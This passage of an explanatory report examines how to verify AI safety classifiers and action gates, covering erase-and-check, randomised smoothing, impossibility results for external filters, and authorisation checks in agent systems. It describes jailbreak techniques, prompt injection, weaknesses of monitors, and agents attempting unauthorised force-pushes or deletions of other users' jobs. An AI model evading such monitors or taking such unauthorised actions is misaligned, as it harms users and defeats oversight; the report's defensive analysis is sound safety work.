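That starting assumption is arbitrary, and developers often know more, for example from how earlier versions performed. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without specifying a probability for every possible failure rate. They state only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs.

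If a developer is already 90% confident that a classifier misses at most one violation in 10,000, they need about 830 trials without a miss to become 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. The 3/*n* rule would require about 3,000. If the developer starts out only 50% confident in the one-in-10,000 figure, they need about 3,270. Nearly all the reduction in trials therefore comes from the initial confidence, which needs its own evidence.

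Rare-event extrapolation estimates a classifier's miss rate from the scores of the violations it caught, so a developer can use it without having observed a miss. Suppose the classifier flags anything that scores 20 or higher, and that out of 1,000 violations, 100 score below 60, ten below 50 and one below 40. If the number keeps falling tenfold for every ten points, about one violation in 100,000 will score below 20 and be missed.

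The estimate depends on the trend continuing, and an unfamiliar kind of violation can break that trend. If one violation in 1,000 is unlike anything in the classifier's training data and scores close to zero, the true miss rate is about 100 times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 violations has a 37% chance of containing none of this kind.

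## What can be proved about a classifier itself?

A proof isn't subject to the limits on testing, but it needs a specification, and nobody has an exact definition of a harmful prompt. Researchers therefore prove properties of a substitute they can define exactly.

When a proof uses a judge's verdicts as a substitute for harm, its value depends on how well the judge detects harm. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) describes an output filter that shows every reply to a judge and replaces any reply the judge flags with a fixed one that the judge accepts. The judge would then accept everything the system sends, whatever the prompt. This is true even if the judge misses half of all harmful replies, because the proof covers only the judge's verdicts.

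### Erase-and-check

A more useful substitute is a filter's decision on a plain harmful request. Some attacks add text to such a request so that the filter misses it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence called erase-and-check, which runs one filter on many shortened copies of a prompt and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

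In the simplest version, the attacker adds text only at the end. Suppose a harmful request has 16 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the attacker adds 12 more. With a limit of 20, erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on a copy without the last token, then without the last two, and so on up to 20. The copy without the last 12 tokens is the original request. If the filter flags the original request, the system blocks the prompt whatever the attacker added, because that copy contains none of the added text. So for any added text within the limit,

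detection rate of erase-and-check with the added text ≥ detection rate of the filter without it

The copies work like redundant layers under an any-flag rule. The same filter checks them all, so its errors may be highly correlated across copies, but the proof holds without independence because it requires only one copy that the attacker can't influence.

Kumar and colleagues built one filter from DistilBERT, a small language model. On its own, this filter missed every harmful prompt when an attack added 20 tokens. It caught all 120 harmful test prompts without added text, so erase-and-check with this filter must also catch all 120, whatever an attacker adds within the limit. A second filter, based on Llama 2, caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts without added text, so erase-and-check with that filter must catch at least 92% of them under any attack within the limit.

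These detection rates are still measurements. By the 3/*n* rule, catching all 120 prompts is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2.5%. Because of the proof, the developer doesn't need to test every possible addition, but still has to test the filter on plain requests.

The number of copies depends on where the attacker can add text. For a prompt of 100 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20, erase-and-check needs this many:

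| Where the added text can be | Copies to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| In separate tokens anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues measured how quickly the last case becomes impractical. With the DistilBERT filter, covering two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, but covering six took 28 seconds. In the simplest case, checking a random 30% of the copies was much faster and still caught over 90% of the attacked prompts. But this shortcut has no guarantee, because it may skip the one copy the proof relies on.

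Every extra copy also adds a chance of a false alarm. If 1,811 checks each raised a false alarm 0.1% of the time, independently, erase-and-check would block 84% of acceptable prompts. In practice it blocked about 2% with the DistilBERT filter, even when the erased block could be up to 30 tokens long and anywhere in the prompt. Correlation probably helps, since copies of the same acceptable prompt are so similar that the filter tends to accept them all. Kumar and colleagues had also trained the filter on shortened acceptable prompts.

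The guarantee doesn't help when an attacker rephrases the whole request, because removing part of the new prompt doesn't recover the original. The inequality still holds, but the rephrased prompt now counts as the "plain" prompt, and the filter may catch such prompts much less often than the short, direct requests in the test set.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this on six open models with 100 public jailbreak prompts. The prompts were in ordinary language, with no separate block of text that carried the attack. Changing how many tokens erase-and-check removed did not change the attack success rate, as Pratap and colleagues had predicted. Nobody had adapted these prompts to the defence, so even a non-adaptive attack can fall outside the guarantee.

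### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, an older method related to erase-and-check, runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority verdict. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the input can reverse it. The largest change the proof covers is called the certified radius.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) credit the method to work on images by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019. An image classifier can add a little random noise to every pixel, but there is no equivalent small change to a word, so Cheng and colleagues hide a random selection of the prompt's tokens in each copy.

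For example, suppose each copy shows five random tokens from a 20-token prompt, and the classifier flags 90% of all possible copies. If an attacker replaces one token, the change appears in 25% of the copies. The other 75% are unchanged, so the classifier gives the same verdicts on them. In the worst case, the share of flagged copies falls from 90% to 65%, which is still a majority, so the prompt is guaranteed to remain flagged. If the attacker replaces two tokens, at least one of the changes appears in about 45% of the copies. The flagged share could then fall to 45%, so the guarantee covers only one replacement.

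The test in Cheng and colleagues' algorithm appears to be too lenient. If *P* is the share of copies that contain no replaced token, the argument above requires the winning verdict to lead by more than 2(1 − *P*), but their algorithm requires a lead of only 1 − 2*P*. It would certify this prompt against six replacements, although two might be enough to reverse the verdict. Their certified radii are therefore unreliable unless a stricter condition also holds.

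Certified radii for safety classifiers have been small. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified a safety detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens by replacing random tokens in copies of the input. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the input. *AdaptDel* (2025) used a version of the method for text classifiers that deletes random tokens, and increased the average radius by over 50% by adapting the share of tokens deleted. But even a radius several times larger wouldn't protect against an attacker who rewrites a whole sentence.

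Majority voting explains part of the difference from erase-and-check. Kumar and colleagues showed that requiring a majority of the shortened copies to be flagged could guarantee detection only for additions of at most half the limit. Erase-and-check covers additions up to the full limit because it needs only one flagged copy. It does not protect against someone who adds text to make an acceptable prompt look harmful, but an attacker has little reason to do that.

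Some smoothing guarantees also depend on assumptions about the attack. *SmoothLLM* (2023) randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt, sends each copy to the model and takes a majority vote over the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attack success instead falls gradually as more characters change. It uses a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once at least *k* characters have changed. This fits the data better, but ε comes from known attacks and may be wrong for new ones. In some tests on Pratap and colleagues' prompts, random character changes increased attack success.

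### Proofs about a region inside the classifier

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) used a different substitute for harm, a region of the classifier's internal representations. Many classifiers first turn a prompt into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. The final step multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A higher total always gives a higher score, so the classifier flags a prompt exactly when its total exceeds a fixed value.

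Their method has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on known harmful prompts and record the point for each one.
2. Draw a box around the points.
3. Find the point in the box with the lowest score.
4. Compare that score with the threshold.

If the lowest-scoring point in the box scores above the threshold, every other point in the box does too. Finding that point doesn't require a search, because it has the smallest value in the box for each coordinate with a positive weight and the largest for each coordinate with a negative weight. These values minimize each term of the score, and therefore the total.

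For example, suppose the points have two coordinates, the total is 2*x* − *y* + 0.5, and the classifier flags any prompt with a total above zero. The worst point in a box has the smallest *x* and the largest *y*:

| Box | Worst point | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* from 1 to 2, *y* from 0 to 2 | (1, 2) | 0.5 | Passes |
| *x* from 0 to 2, *y* from 0 to 2 | (0, 2) | −1.5 | Fails |

The first result covers infinitely many points but requires checking only one. The second doesn't necessarily mean the classifier has missed a harmful prompt. Suppose the known harmful prompts are at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Their totals are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the classifier flags all three. But the smallest upright box around them fails because it includes the empty corner (0, 2).

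Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating each box to fit the points. In the example, the rotated box shrinks to the line between (0, 0) and (2, 2). Every point on that line has a total of at least 0.5, so the box passes. But real classifiers use hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and even a rotated box can contain a lot of empty space.

### What the three classifiers showed

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew boxes around the classifiers' representations of 10,000 toxic exchanges. They tried a single box for each classifier and a set of smaller boxes around clusters. Both arrangements failed for all three classifiers.

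They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated the share of each distribution above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage. The table compares this coverage with results from ordinary tests on 100 toxic and 100 harmless exchanges. For BERT and GPT-2, the first threshold balances misses and false alarms, and the second is low enough to catch every toxic exchange in the test. For Llama, a single threshold does both.

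| Classifier and threshold | Toxic exchanges caught | False alarms | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT at 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT at 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 at 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 at 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B at 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |

Certified coverage predicted test performance poorly. Llama made the fewest errors but had lower coverage than GPT-2. BERT caught 86 of the 100 toxic exchanges with 55% coverage, which suggests that the fitted distribution was a poor match or that the test exchanges were unusually easy. At the lower threshold, BERT's coverage rose to 100%, but it blocked more than half of the harmless exchanges.

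The coverage figure is calculated exactly, but from an approximate model of the data, so it is closer to an estimate than a proof. Even 100% coverage doesn't mean the classifier catches every toxic exchange. One of the 10,000 scored only 0.07 with BERT, well below the lower threshold. Counting how many of the 10,000 scored above each threshold would help check the fitted distributions.

### What a failed box means

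A failed box proves that some point in it scores below the threshold, but there may be no text that produces that point. Kezins and colleagues can't convert a failing point back into a prompt. They report that each classifier gave some of the known toxic exchanges very low scores, as evidence that the failures reflect real weaknesses. The lowest was 0.003 for Llama, whose threshold was 0.80.

This establishes that the classifiers miss real toxic exchanges, but it also makes the failure of the single boxes uninformative. A box drawn around all the points includes the ones the classifier misses, so it must fail. Running the classifier on the same 10,000 exchanges would reveal these misses without any proof.

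The smaller boxes are harder to interpret, because the clustering method can leave out unusual points. They may have failed because of known misses, empty corners or both. A researcher could separate these explanations by removing the exchanges that the classifier misses and redrawing the boxes. Any box that still failed would contain a weak point that the known exchanges hadn't revealed, though that point might not correspond to any text.

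A pass would cover every prompt whose representation falls inside the box, including untested ones, but a new harmful prompt may fall outside it. When Kezins and colleagues drew a single box for Llama from 9,900 toxic exchanges, only 23 of the 100 they had held back fell inside it. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls the mismatch between such regions and real sentences the "embedding gap".

The proof also covers only the classifier's final step, not the earlier steps that turn text into a point, so a small change in wording might still move a harmful prompt out of the box. Erase-and-check avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to the text itself.

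### Combining certificates

A certificate is a statement about a classifier that has been proved under stated assumptions. Suppose a certificate shows that classifier A flags every prompt in some set. Under the any-flag rule, a stack containing A blocks every prompt in that set, because no other layer can reverse the block. If another certificate shows that classifier B flags every prompt in a different set, a stack containing both classifiers blocks every prompt in either set, whether or not their errors are independent.

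Correlation still affects how much B adds. Suppose the developer uses both filters inside erase-and-check. The stack is guaranteed to block a request with added text if either filter flags the plain version, so its guaranteed detection rate is 100% minus the joint miss rate on plain requests. With the miss rates from the email test, that is 98% under independence and at least 90% whatever the correlation. The developer can estimate the real figure without simulating attacks, and an adaptive adversary who can only add text within the limit can't push detection below it.

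A developer can combine certificates in this way only if they apply to the same inputs. A box for BERT and a box for Llama are regions in different spaces, so the developer can't merge them directly. Each box defines a set of prompts, those whose representations fall inside it, and the stack would block any prompt in either set. But the only general way to find out whether a prompt is in one of these sets is to run the classifier on it.

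Other rules preserve less of the layers' guarantees. Under an all-flag rule, the stack is guaranteed to block a prompt only if every layer has a certificate covering it. Under a majority vote among three layers, certificates for two layers are enough.

Some ways of combining classifiers can make their certificates invalid for the combined system. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies cascades of image classifiers. A cascade tries its classifiers in order and uses the first one that can certify that small changes to the image won't change its answer. Suppose the first classifier can't certify an image, but the second certifies it as a cat. After a small change, the first classifier might certify the new image as a dog, and the cascade would use that answer instead. Each certificate is correct for its own classifier, but the cascade's answer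 has changed.

Mangal and colleagues found such changes for up to 88% of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. One cascade's claimed certified accuracy was 97% on test images, but its accuracy under attack was as low as 11%. A safety stack can have the same weakness if an early layer can approve an action before a certified classifier examines it, as a user's allow rule can in Claude Code. A pure any-flag stack avoids this because its layers can only block.

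### When filtering is computationally intractable

Even when a defence is exactly specified, proving that it fails can be much easier than proving that it is safe, because one prompt that gets through is enough to prove failure. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* studies the problem of deciding whether any defence in a system's list of possible defences is safe for every prompt. This problem is co-NP-complete, so a "no" has a short proof (one successful prompt for each defence), but most computer scientists expect that a "yes" sometimes has none.

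Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a stronger limit for filters that sit outside a model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. If such a filter blocks 2% of the innocent prompts, it will block only about 2% of the harmful ones.

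The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time, even with many processors. Cryptographers have plausible candidates but no proof that any is secure.

A stack of external filters is itself a filter, so the theorem applies to it as long as its total running time stays well below the model's. In this setting, adding more filters doesn't help, however different they are. If the model cooperates with the attacker, the proof by Ball and colleagues needs only cryptographic assumptions that are more common, and the result also covers filters that run longer than the model.

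Ball and colleagues also proved that, for some models and definitions of harm, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful outputs from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. This result concerns cases where harm is difficult to judge from the output. They point out that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

All these theorems prove that certain models exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may be contrived. They reply that vulnerabilities that once looked artificial have caused real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The theorems show that no way of building external filters works for every model, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that such filters can't make AI systems safe. A particular model may have no such hidden behaviour, but a developer who can only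 send it prompts and read its replies may be unable to confirm this.

The theorems leave several options open. A prompt filter might work if it has as much computing power as the model and the model isn't cooperating with the attacker. Ball and colleagues object that developers would then have to make the filter trustworthy, and could use it in place of the model. The theorems don't cover filters that read the model's internal computations. An external filter can still have a low miss rate on the harmful prompts that people actually send, and a developer can estimate that rate by testing. The theorems also don't prevent a program from enforcing a rule that is easy to check, such as a daily limit on payments.

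## Can a classifier establish that an action is authorised?

A gate can enforce a daily payment limit because the limit depends only on the payments. Whether an action is authorised also depends on whether someone entitled to permit it has done so, so authorisation is a relation between a person, an action, a target and a time. A grant is a record of this permission that a program can check.

Suppose a shop manager lets Priya's agent refund order 1182 until the end of Friday. This permission doesn't cover a refund by another employee's agent, a cancellation of the order, a refund of order 1183 or a refund on Saturday, even though Saturday's command would be the same as Friday's. It also doesn't authorise any refund if the manager has no power to approve refunds.

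### Same action, different permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether classifiers follow this relation. It uses 50 scenarios, each of which places one operation in four contexts. The operation and the policy stay the same, and only the evidence of permission changes, such as a grant's scope, status or issuer. The operation is authorised in two contexts and unauthorised in the other two, so a classifier that always allows or always blocks gets half of them wrong. Three security specialists labelled all 200 contexts separately and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest.

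Two of the eight classifiers judged all 160 test contexts correctly: Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, and OpenAI's Safeguard, which applies a written policy. So a classifier can interpret a permission correctly when its input includes the evidence. But the 160 contexts come from only 40 scenarios, and if each scenario counts as one independent case, a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of up to about 7%.

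Qwen3Guard, a classifier that looked only for harmful content, did far worse. It allowed all 80 authorised requests, but also 72 of the 80 unauthorised ones. Each operation appears in both groups, so a classifier can't separate the groups by how harmful the operation looks.

A classifier can also seem to enforce permissions without judging them. In one run, the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B had to give its findings and evidence along with its decision, and it let through none of the 80 unauthorised requests. But 58 of those were blocked because the program couldn't parse the model's reply. The same fault stopped many authorised requests, and only ten of the 80 authorised requests went through. When Jing and colleagues forced the model to use a fixed output format, 71 authorised requests went through, and still no unauthorised ones did.

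### The confused deputy

A program can have real authority and use it on behalf of the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to it, and the compiler overwrote the records.

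The compiler and the operating system both worked as designed. The compiler had a valid licence, but Tymshare had issued it for writing statistics, and the user had no right to write to the billing file.

Hardy explains why checking file names would not have solved the problem. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse every file in its home directory either, because some users might have legitimate access to files there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added a new sensitive file.

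Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the rights of whoever ran it, and no way to keep them apart. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which authority to use for each request. This would have stopped the overwriting, but some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, single objects that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only with a capability that the user had supplied.

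A classifier monitoring the compiler would have detected a trusted program with a valid licence opening a file in its own directory. To recognise the request as unauthorised, it would have needed information about whose instruction the compiler was carrying out. An AI agent that can send email for its user is in a similar position to the compiler when it reads a web page containing a prompt injection.

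### Evidence that looks like consent

In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged consent rather than danger. Anthropic says "approval-shaped evidence" misled it. In each of Anthropic's examples, this evidence matches only some parts of the authorisation relation.

In one example, a user tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The agent tries a force-push, which replaces the history of a shared branch and can erase other people's work. The instruction came from the right person, about the right target and at the right time, but it doesn't name the action. It could mean anything from fixing typos to rewriting the pull request's history.

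An earlier approval can also mislead the classifier. Anthropic says of such cases that "one approval isn't a pattern". For example, a user who approved one force-push in the morning hasn't necessarily permitted another in the afternoon.

The target can also be uncertain when the action is clear. In an incident adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic says auto mode should block this, because the job might belong to someone else. If it does, the user couldn't have authorised the deletion even by giving the exact job number.

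Delegation between agents can obscure who gave an instruction. An orchestrator is an agent that hands parts of its task to other agents, called subagents. In the subagent's record, the orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. Suppose a user asks why some tests are failing, and the orchestrator tells a subagent to delete the test database. To a classifier that sees only the subagent's record, this instruction would look like a direct order from the user.

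Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates a task, while the record still shows that an agent chose the task. This check can stop the delegation. When the subagent finishes, a second check reviews its actions in case something it read has compromised it. The second check can only add a warning to the results.

Anthropic tried to fix the consent errors by changing the classifier's prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Some of these errors may come from misjudging what the user's words cover. Others may occur because the record doesn't show whether the user authorised the action, which no change to the prompt can fix.

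### Identical records

Suppose users on 100 different clusters type "cancel my job", and each agent proposes to cancel job 4417. In 70 cases, job 4417 is the user's only job, so cancelling it is authorised. In the other 30, it belongs to a colleague. The classifier receives the user's message and the proposed command but not the agent's search results, so its input is identical in all 100 cases.

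A rule that always gives the same verdict on the same record must either block all 100 or allow all 100. A rule that decides partly at random can block some of them, but it is no more likely to block an unauthorised cancellation than an authorised one. If it blocks 40% of the records, it will on average block 40% of each group.

More judges don't change this. Suppose each judge blocks a random 40% of the records, independently of the others:

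| | Share blocked | Unauthorised blocked, of 30 | Authorised blocked, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 12 | 28 |
| Five judges, any flag blocks | 92% | 27.7 | 64.6 |
| Five judges, majority blocks | 32% | 9.5 | 22.2 |
| Five judges, all must flag | 1% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The judges' misses are independent here, so their miss rates multiply under the any-flag rule, and five judges reduce the miss rate from 60% to 7.8%. But the share of authorised cancellations that get through also falls from 60% to 7.8%. In every row, 30% of the blocked cancellations are unauthorised, the same as in a random selection. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate always add up to 100%, so reducing one raises the other by the same amount.

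The developer can still decide whether to block or allow all 100 cancellations by comparing the damage each choice would do. Blocking them all is worthwhile if cancelling a colleague's job does more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as much damage as a needless block. That choice may be sensible, but it doesn't establish which cancellations are authorised.

### The best possible test

Real judges see many kinds of records, some more suspicious than others. In July 2026, Ray extended the argument to this situation using a result that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933. According to Ray's theorem, whatever information a gate can read before it decides, and whatever the limit on its miss rate, a single test achieves the lowest possible false-alarm rate. No ensemble of judges using the same information can beat that test within the same limit.

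The test ranks records by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a record is among unauthorised actions than among authorised ones. It blocks records with ratios above a cut-off and may decide at random for records at the cut-off.

For example, if we add 100 sessions in which the user gave the job number, and two of those users typed a colleague's number by mistake, there are now 32 unauthorised cancellations and 168 authorised ones. The vague request appears in 30 of the 32 and in 70 of the 168, so its likelihood ratio is 2.25, compared with 0.11 for the specific request. The best test therefore blocks vague requests first, which leaves two misses and 70 false alarms. Blocking the specific requests as well would catch the last two unauthorised cancellations, but would also add 98 false alarms.

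The theorem applies to one decision at a time, made before the action runs. It assumes that the mix of cases is fixed and that the gate's decisions don't affect the records. This assumption fails when a block changes what the agent proposes next, and Ray analyses that situation separately. The theorem also doesn't cover an ensemble in which one judge can look up a fact that the others can't, because the ensemble then has more information than any single judge.

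### Why real judges can gain from voting

The best test requires the exact likelihood ratio of every record, which a developer won't have. Real judges perform worse than that test, but combining their votes can recover some of the lost performance.

Suppose a judge tries to block vague requests and allow specific ones, but misreads 20% of the records. If three such judges make independent mistakes, their majority misreads only 10.4%. Applied to the 200 sessions, this gives:

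| | Misses, of 32 | False alarms, of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 7.6 | 75.6 |
| Majority of three | 4.9 | 72.9 |
| No misreading | 2 | 70 |

The vote reduces both kinds of error, which is impossible when every record is identical. Adding judges who make independent mistakes would bring the majority closer to the last row but never past it. If the judges tend to misread the same records, as the correlated errors in Kohli's panel suggest they might, the majority will improve less and may level off well before reaching that row.

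Ray found a small gain of this kind on AgentDojo. The best of three judges gave a violation a higher score than an acceptable request 81.4% of the time, counting ties as half. Averaging the three judges' scores raised this to 83.9%. Ray presents these figures as descriptive and didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance.

A second experiment by Jing and colleagues shows how much the gain depends on which judges a developer combines. They took 1,215 access requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that decide such requests from formal policies. The judges saw the policy, the request and the relevant facts. The two programs produced the reference answers from the same material, so the best possible test makes no errors here, and every wrong decision by a judge is a failure to use what it was given. The combinations follow the any-flag rule:

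| | Unauthorised requests approved, of 448 | Authorised requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Both Qwen models | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

The 27B model does better alone than combined with the 9B model, which catches no unauthorised requests that the 27B model misses and rejects another 109 authorised ones. For a developer who already uses the 9B model, though, adding the 27B model removes 260 wrong approvals and loses only eight correct ones.

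Adding Safeguard to the 27B model removes its one wrong approval, which had let a user, Bob, view a folder because he owned a document inside it. But it also causes 171 authorised requests to be refused. A bank might accept that trade for large transfers, but Jing and colleagues warn that users who meet so many wrong refusals may switch the checks off or grant broader permissions.

### Information that separates the cases

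If the gate can look up who owns job 4417, it can classify all 100 identical records correctly by checking whether the owner is the user. The lookup returns the user's name in 70 cases and a colleague's in 30.

Anthropic added information of this kind when it strengthened auto mode against Apollo's attacks. Before the agent publishes code, the classifier now receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A command that is routine when it sends code to a team's private repository can leak the code if the repository is public. Before a command that could discard uncommitted changes, the classifier also receives the repository's git status, which lists them.

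These facts describe what an action would do, not whether the user has permitted it. They still help a classifier judge permission, because an instruction often covers some effects and not others. "Reset the branch" may be adequate permission when no work would be lost, but it is a poor basis for deleting a day's work.

*Shall We Approve?* tested this idea with pairs of tasks in which the request, the command and the files are the same except for the code of one tool. The tool destroys a file the user needs in one version and is harmless in the other. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove old build files and recompile. The usual command for this runs instructions stored in the project, which could delete either the build files or the source code. A classifier that reads only the request and the command gets the same input for both versions, so it cannot tell them apart.

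The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records the effects. A language model then compares those effects with the user's request. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state.

Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the 102 dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems, and it blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Systems that relied on text tended to block both versions of a task or neither. Giving the approver predicted effects reduced harm but not false alarms, whereas giving it the observed effects reduced both. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a sent email, so it runs commands with the network disabled. A language model still decides whether the observed effects fall within the request.

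Data from Snowflake, a company that stores and processes data for other businesses, show how misleading an action's appearance can be in real work. Snowflake built a detector for cyber misuse by people using AI agents, and reviewed 610 internal sessions that it had flagged. The review considered the original requests, the agents' actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcomes:

| Result of the review | Sessions |
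|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |

92% of the flagged sessions were authorised. Many involved security reviews, permission checks or troubleshooting, which can look much like an attack. Snowflake concluded that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context.

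The detector selected these sessions, so the figures don't measure how many unauthorised sessions it missed or how common such sessions are at Snowflake. The company also did the review itself and doesn't present the results as the detector's accuracy in ordinary use.

Extra information helps only if the judge can use it. In each of Ray's 123 pairs, the two tool calls were identical and only the source of the instruction differed. When the judges' input included that source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the rest, while a model with half a billion gave both calls the same score in every pair.

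More information can make a real classifier worse, as happened when Anthropic let its classifier read the agent's explanations and tool results. Ray's theorem allows this, because it guarantees only that the best possible rule won't get worse. The source of the information also matters. A cluster's own database is more reliable evidence of who owns a job than text the agent has read, because an outsider may have written that text.

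### When nobody has issued a grant

The strictest policy would allow only actions covered by an explicit grant, but people's instructions are rarely that explicit. A user who types "pay the plumber what we agreed" has authorised a payment, but no program can determine the recipient and amount from those words alone, so someone or something has to interpret them.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that raised false alarms in 22 test runs. In 15 of them, the user had approved the recipient in ordinary language, but the system's allowlist didn't take that approval into account. In another case, the user had asked the agent to post on a website, and the agent posted on a particular page of it. Whether that was authorised depended on whether the request covered the whole site.

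Users could write more rules in advance, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that a rule telling the agent to ask first still leaves the user to decide about each action it covers. People who face many such requests often stop reading them. In Anthropic's study, auto mode stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did.

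This is a good argument for using a classifier, but the commands in that study were clearly dangerous, so the study is weak evidence about how well a classifier interprets permissions. When Ji and colleagues made the permission itself unclear, auto mode blocked unauthorised and acceptable actions at nearly the same rate. A classifier may still interpret vague requests better than an inattentive person, but these two studies don't establish that.

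An attentive user knows what they meant better than any classifier can, so asking them is different from adding another classifier. Their answer can supply a missing fact, and it can also create a permission that didn't exist before. Even a yes given out of habit permits the action, which is one reason approval prompts can lead to authorised actions that do a lot of damage.

A classifier can make such questions rarer and more useful by allowing clear cases and asking about doubtful ones. "Cancel job 4417, which belongs to a colleague?" lets the user see the mistake, while "Allow this command?" gives them little information. The user's yes still wouldn't authorise the cancellation, because permission has to come from the colleague or someone else with authority over the job.

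## What can guarantee that only authorised actions run?

If the colleague permits the cancellation and someone records that permission as a grant, a program can check that the agent, action, job number and time in the proposed command match the grant, without having to interpret what anyone meant. This check becomes a guarantee only if the developer ensures that every action goes through it and that a gate can enforce the rule.

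### The reference monitor

Security engineers have had a standard design for such a gate since 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in a planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another resource. It has to meet three requirements:

1. Every attempt passes through the monitor.
2. The programs it controls can't alter it.
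3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

The first requirement is complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through the monitor. A gate on the assistant's transfer tool would fail this requirement if the assistant could also use a browser that is logged in to the user's bank. The gate would fail the second requirement, that the monitor be tamper-proof, if the assistant could edit the list of approved recipients. The third requirement, that the monitor be simple enough to verify fully, rules out a language model, because nobody can work out how the model will respond to every possible request. A daily cap on transfers takes only a few lines of code, which a reviewer can check completely.

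### Which rules a gate can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program and can stop it can enforce only rules whose violations each happen at a definite step. "Never exceed the cap" is such a rule, because a particular transfer takes the total over. "Every customer eventually gets a reply" isn't, because the reply could always still come. Computer scientists call rules of the first kind safety properties, even when they have nothing to do with harm.

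Ray adapted this result to tool calls, which are often irreversible. The gate must never let a violation through, and it must never block or change an action in a run that follows the rule. It can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute, from the actions so far, whether the next one would break it. The gate then only has to keep its records up to date and refuse any action that would break the rule.

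Suppose the rule is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the money is gone even if the confirmation never comes. If the gate blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have come. A more powerful monitor, called an edit automaton, could hold the payment and release it when the confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate has to decide on each action when the agent proposes it. The developer can avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment, which turns the rule into a safety property.

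Requiring the confirmation within an hour of the payment would not have the same effect. A violation would then happen at a definite moment, but the gate couldn't prevent it, because it can't stop time from passing or make a confirmation arrive.

### The assistant's three policies

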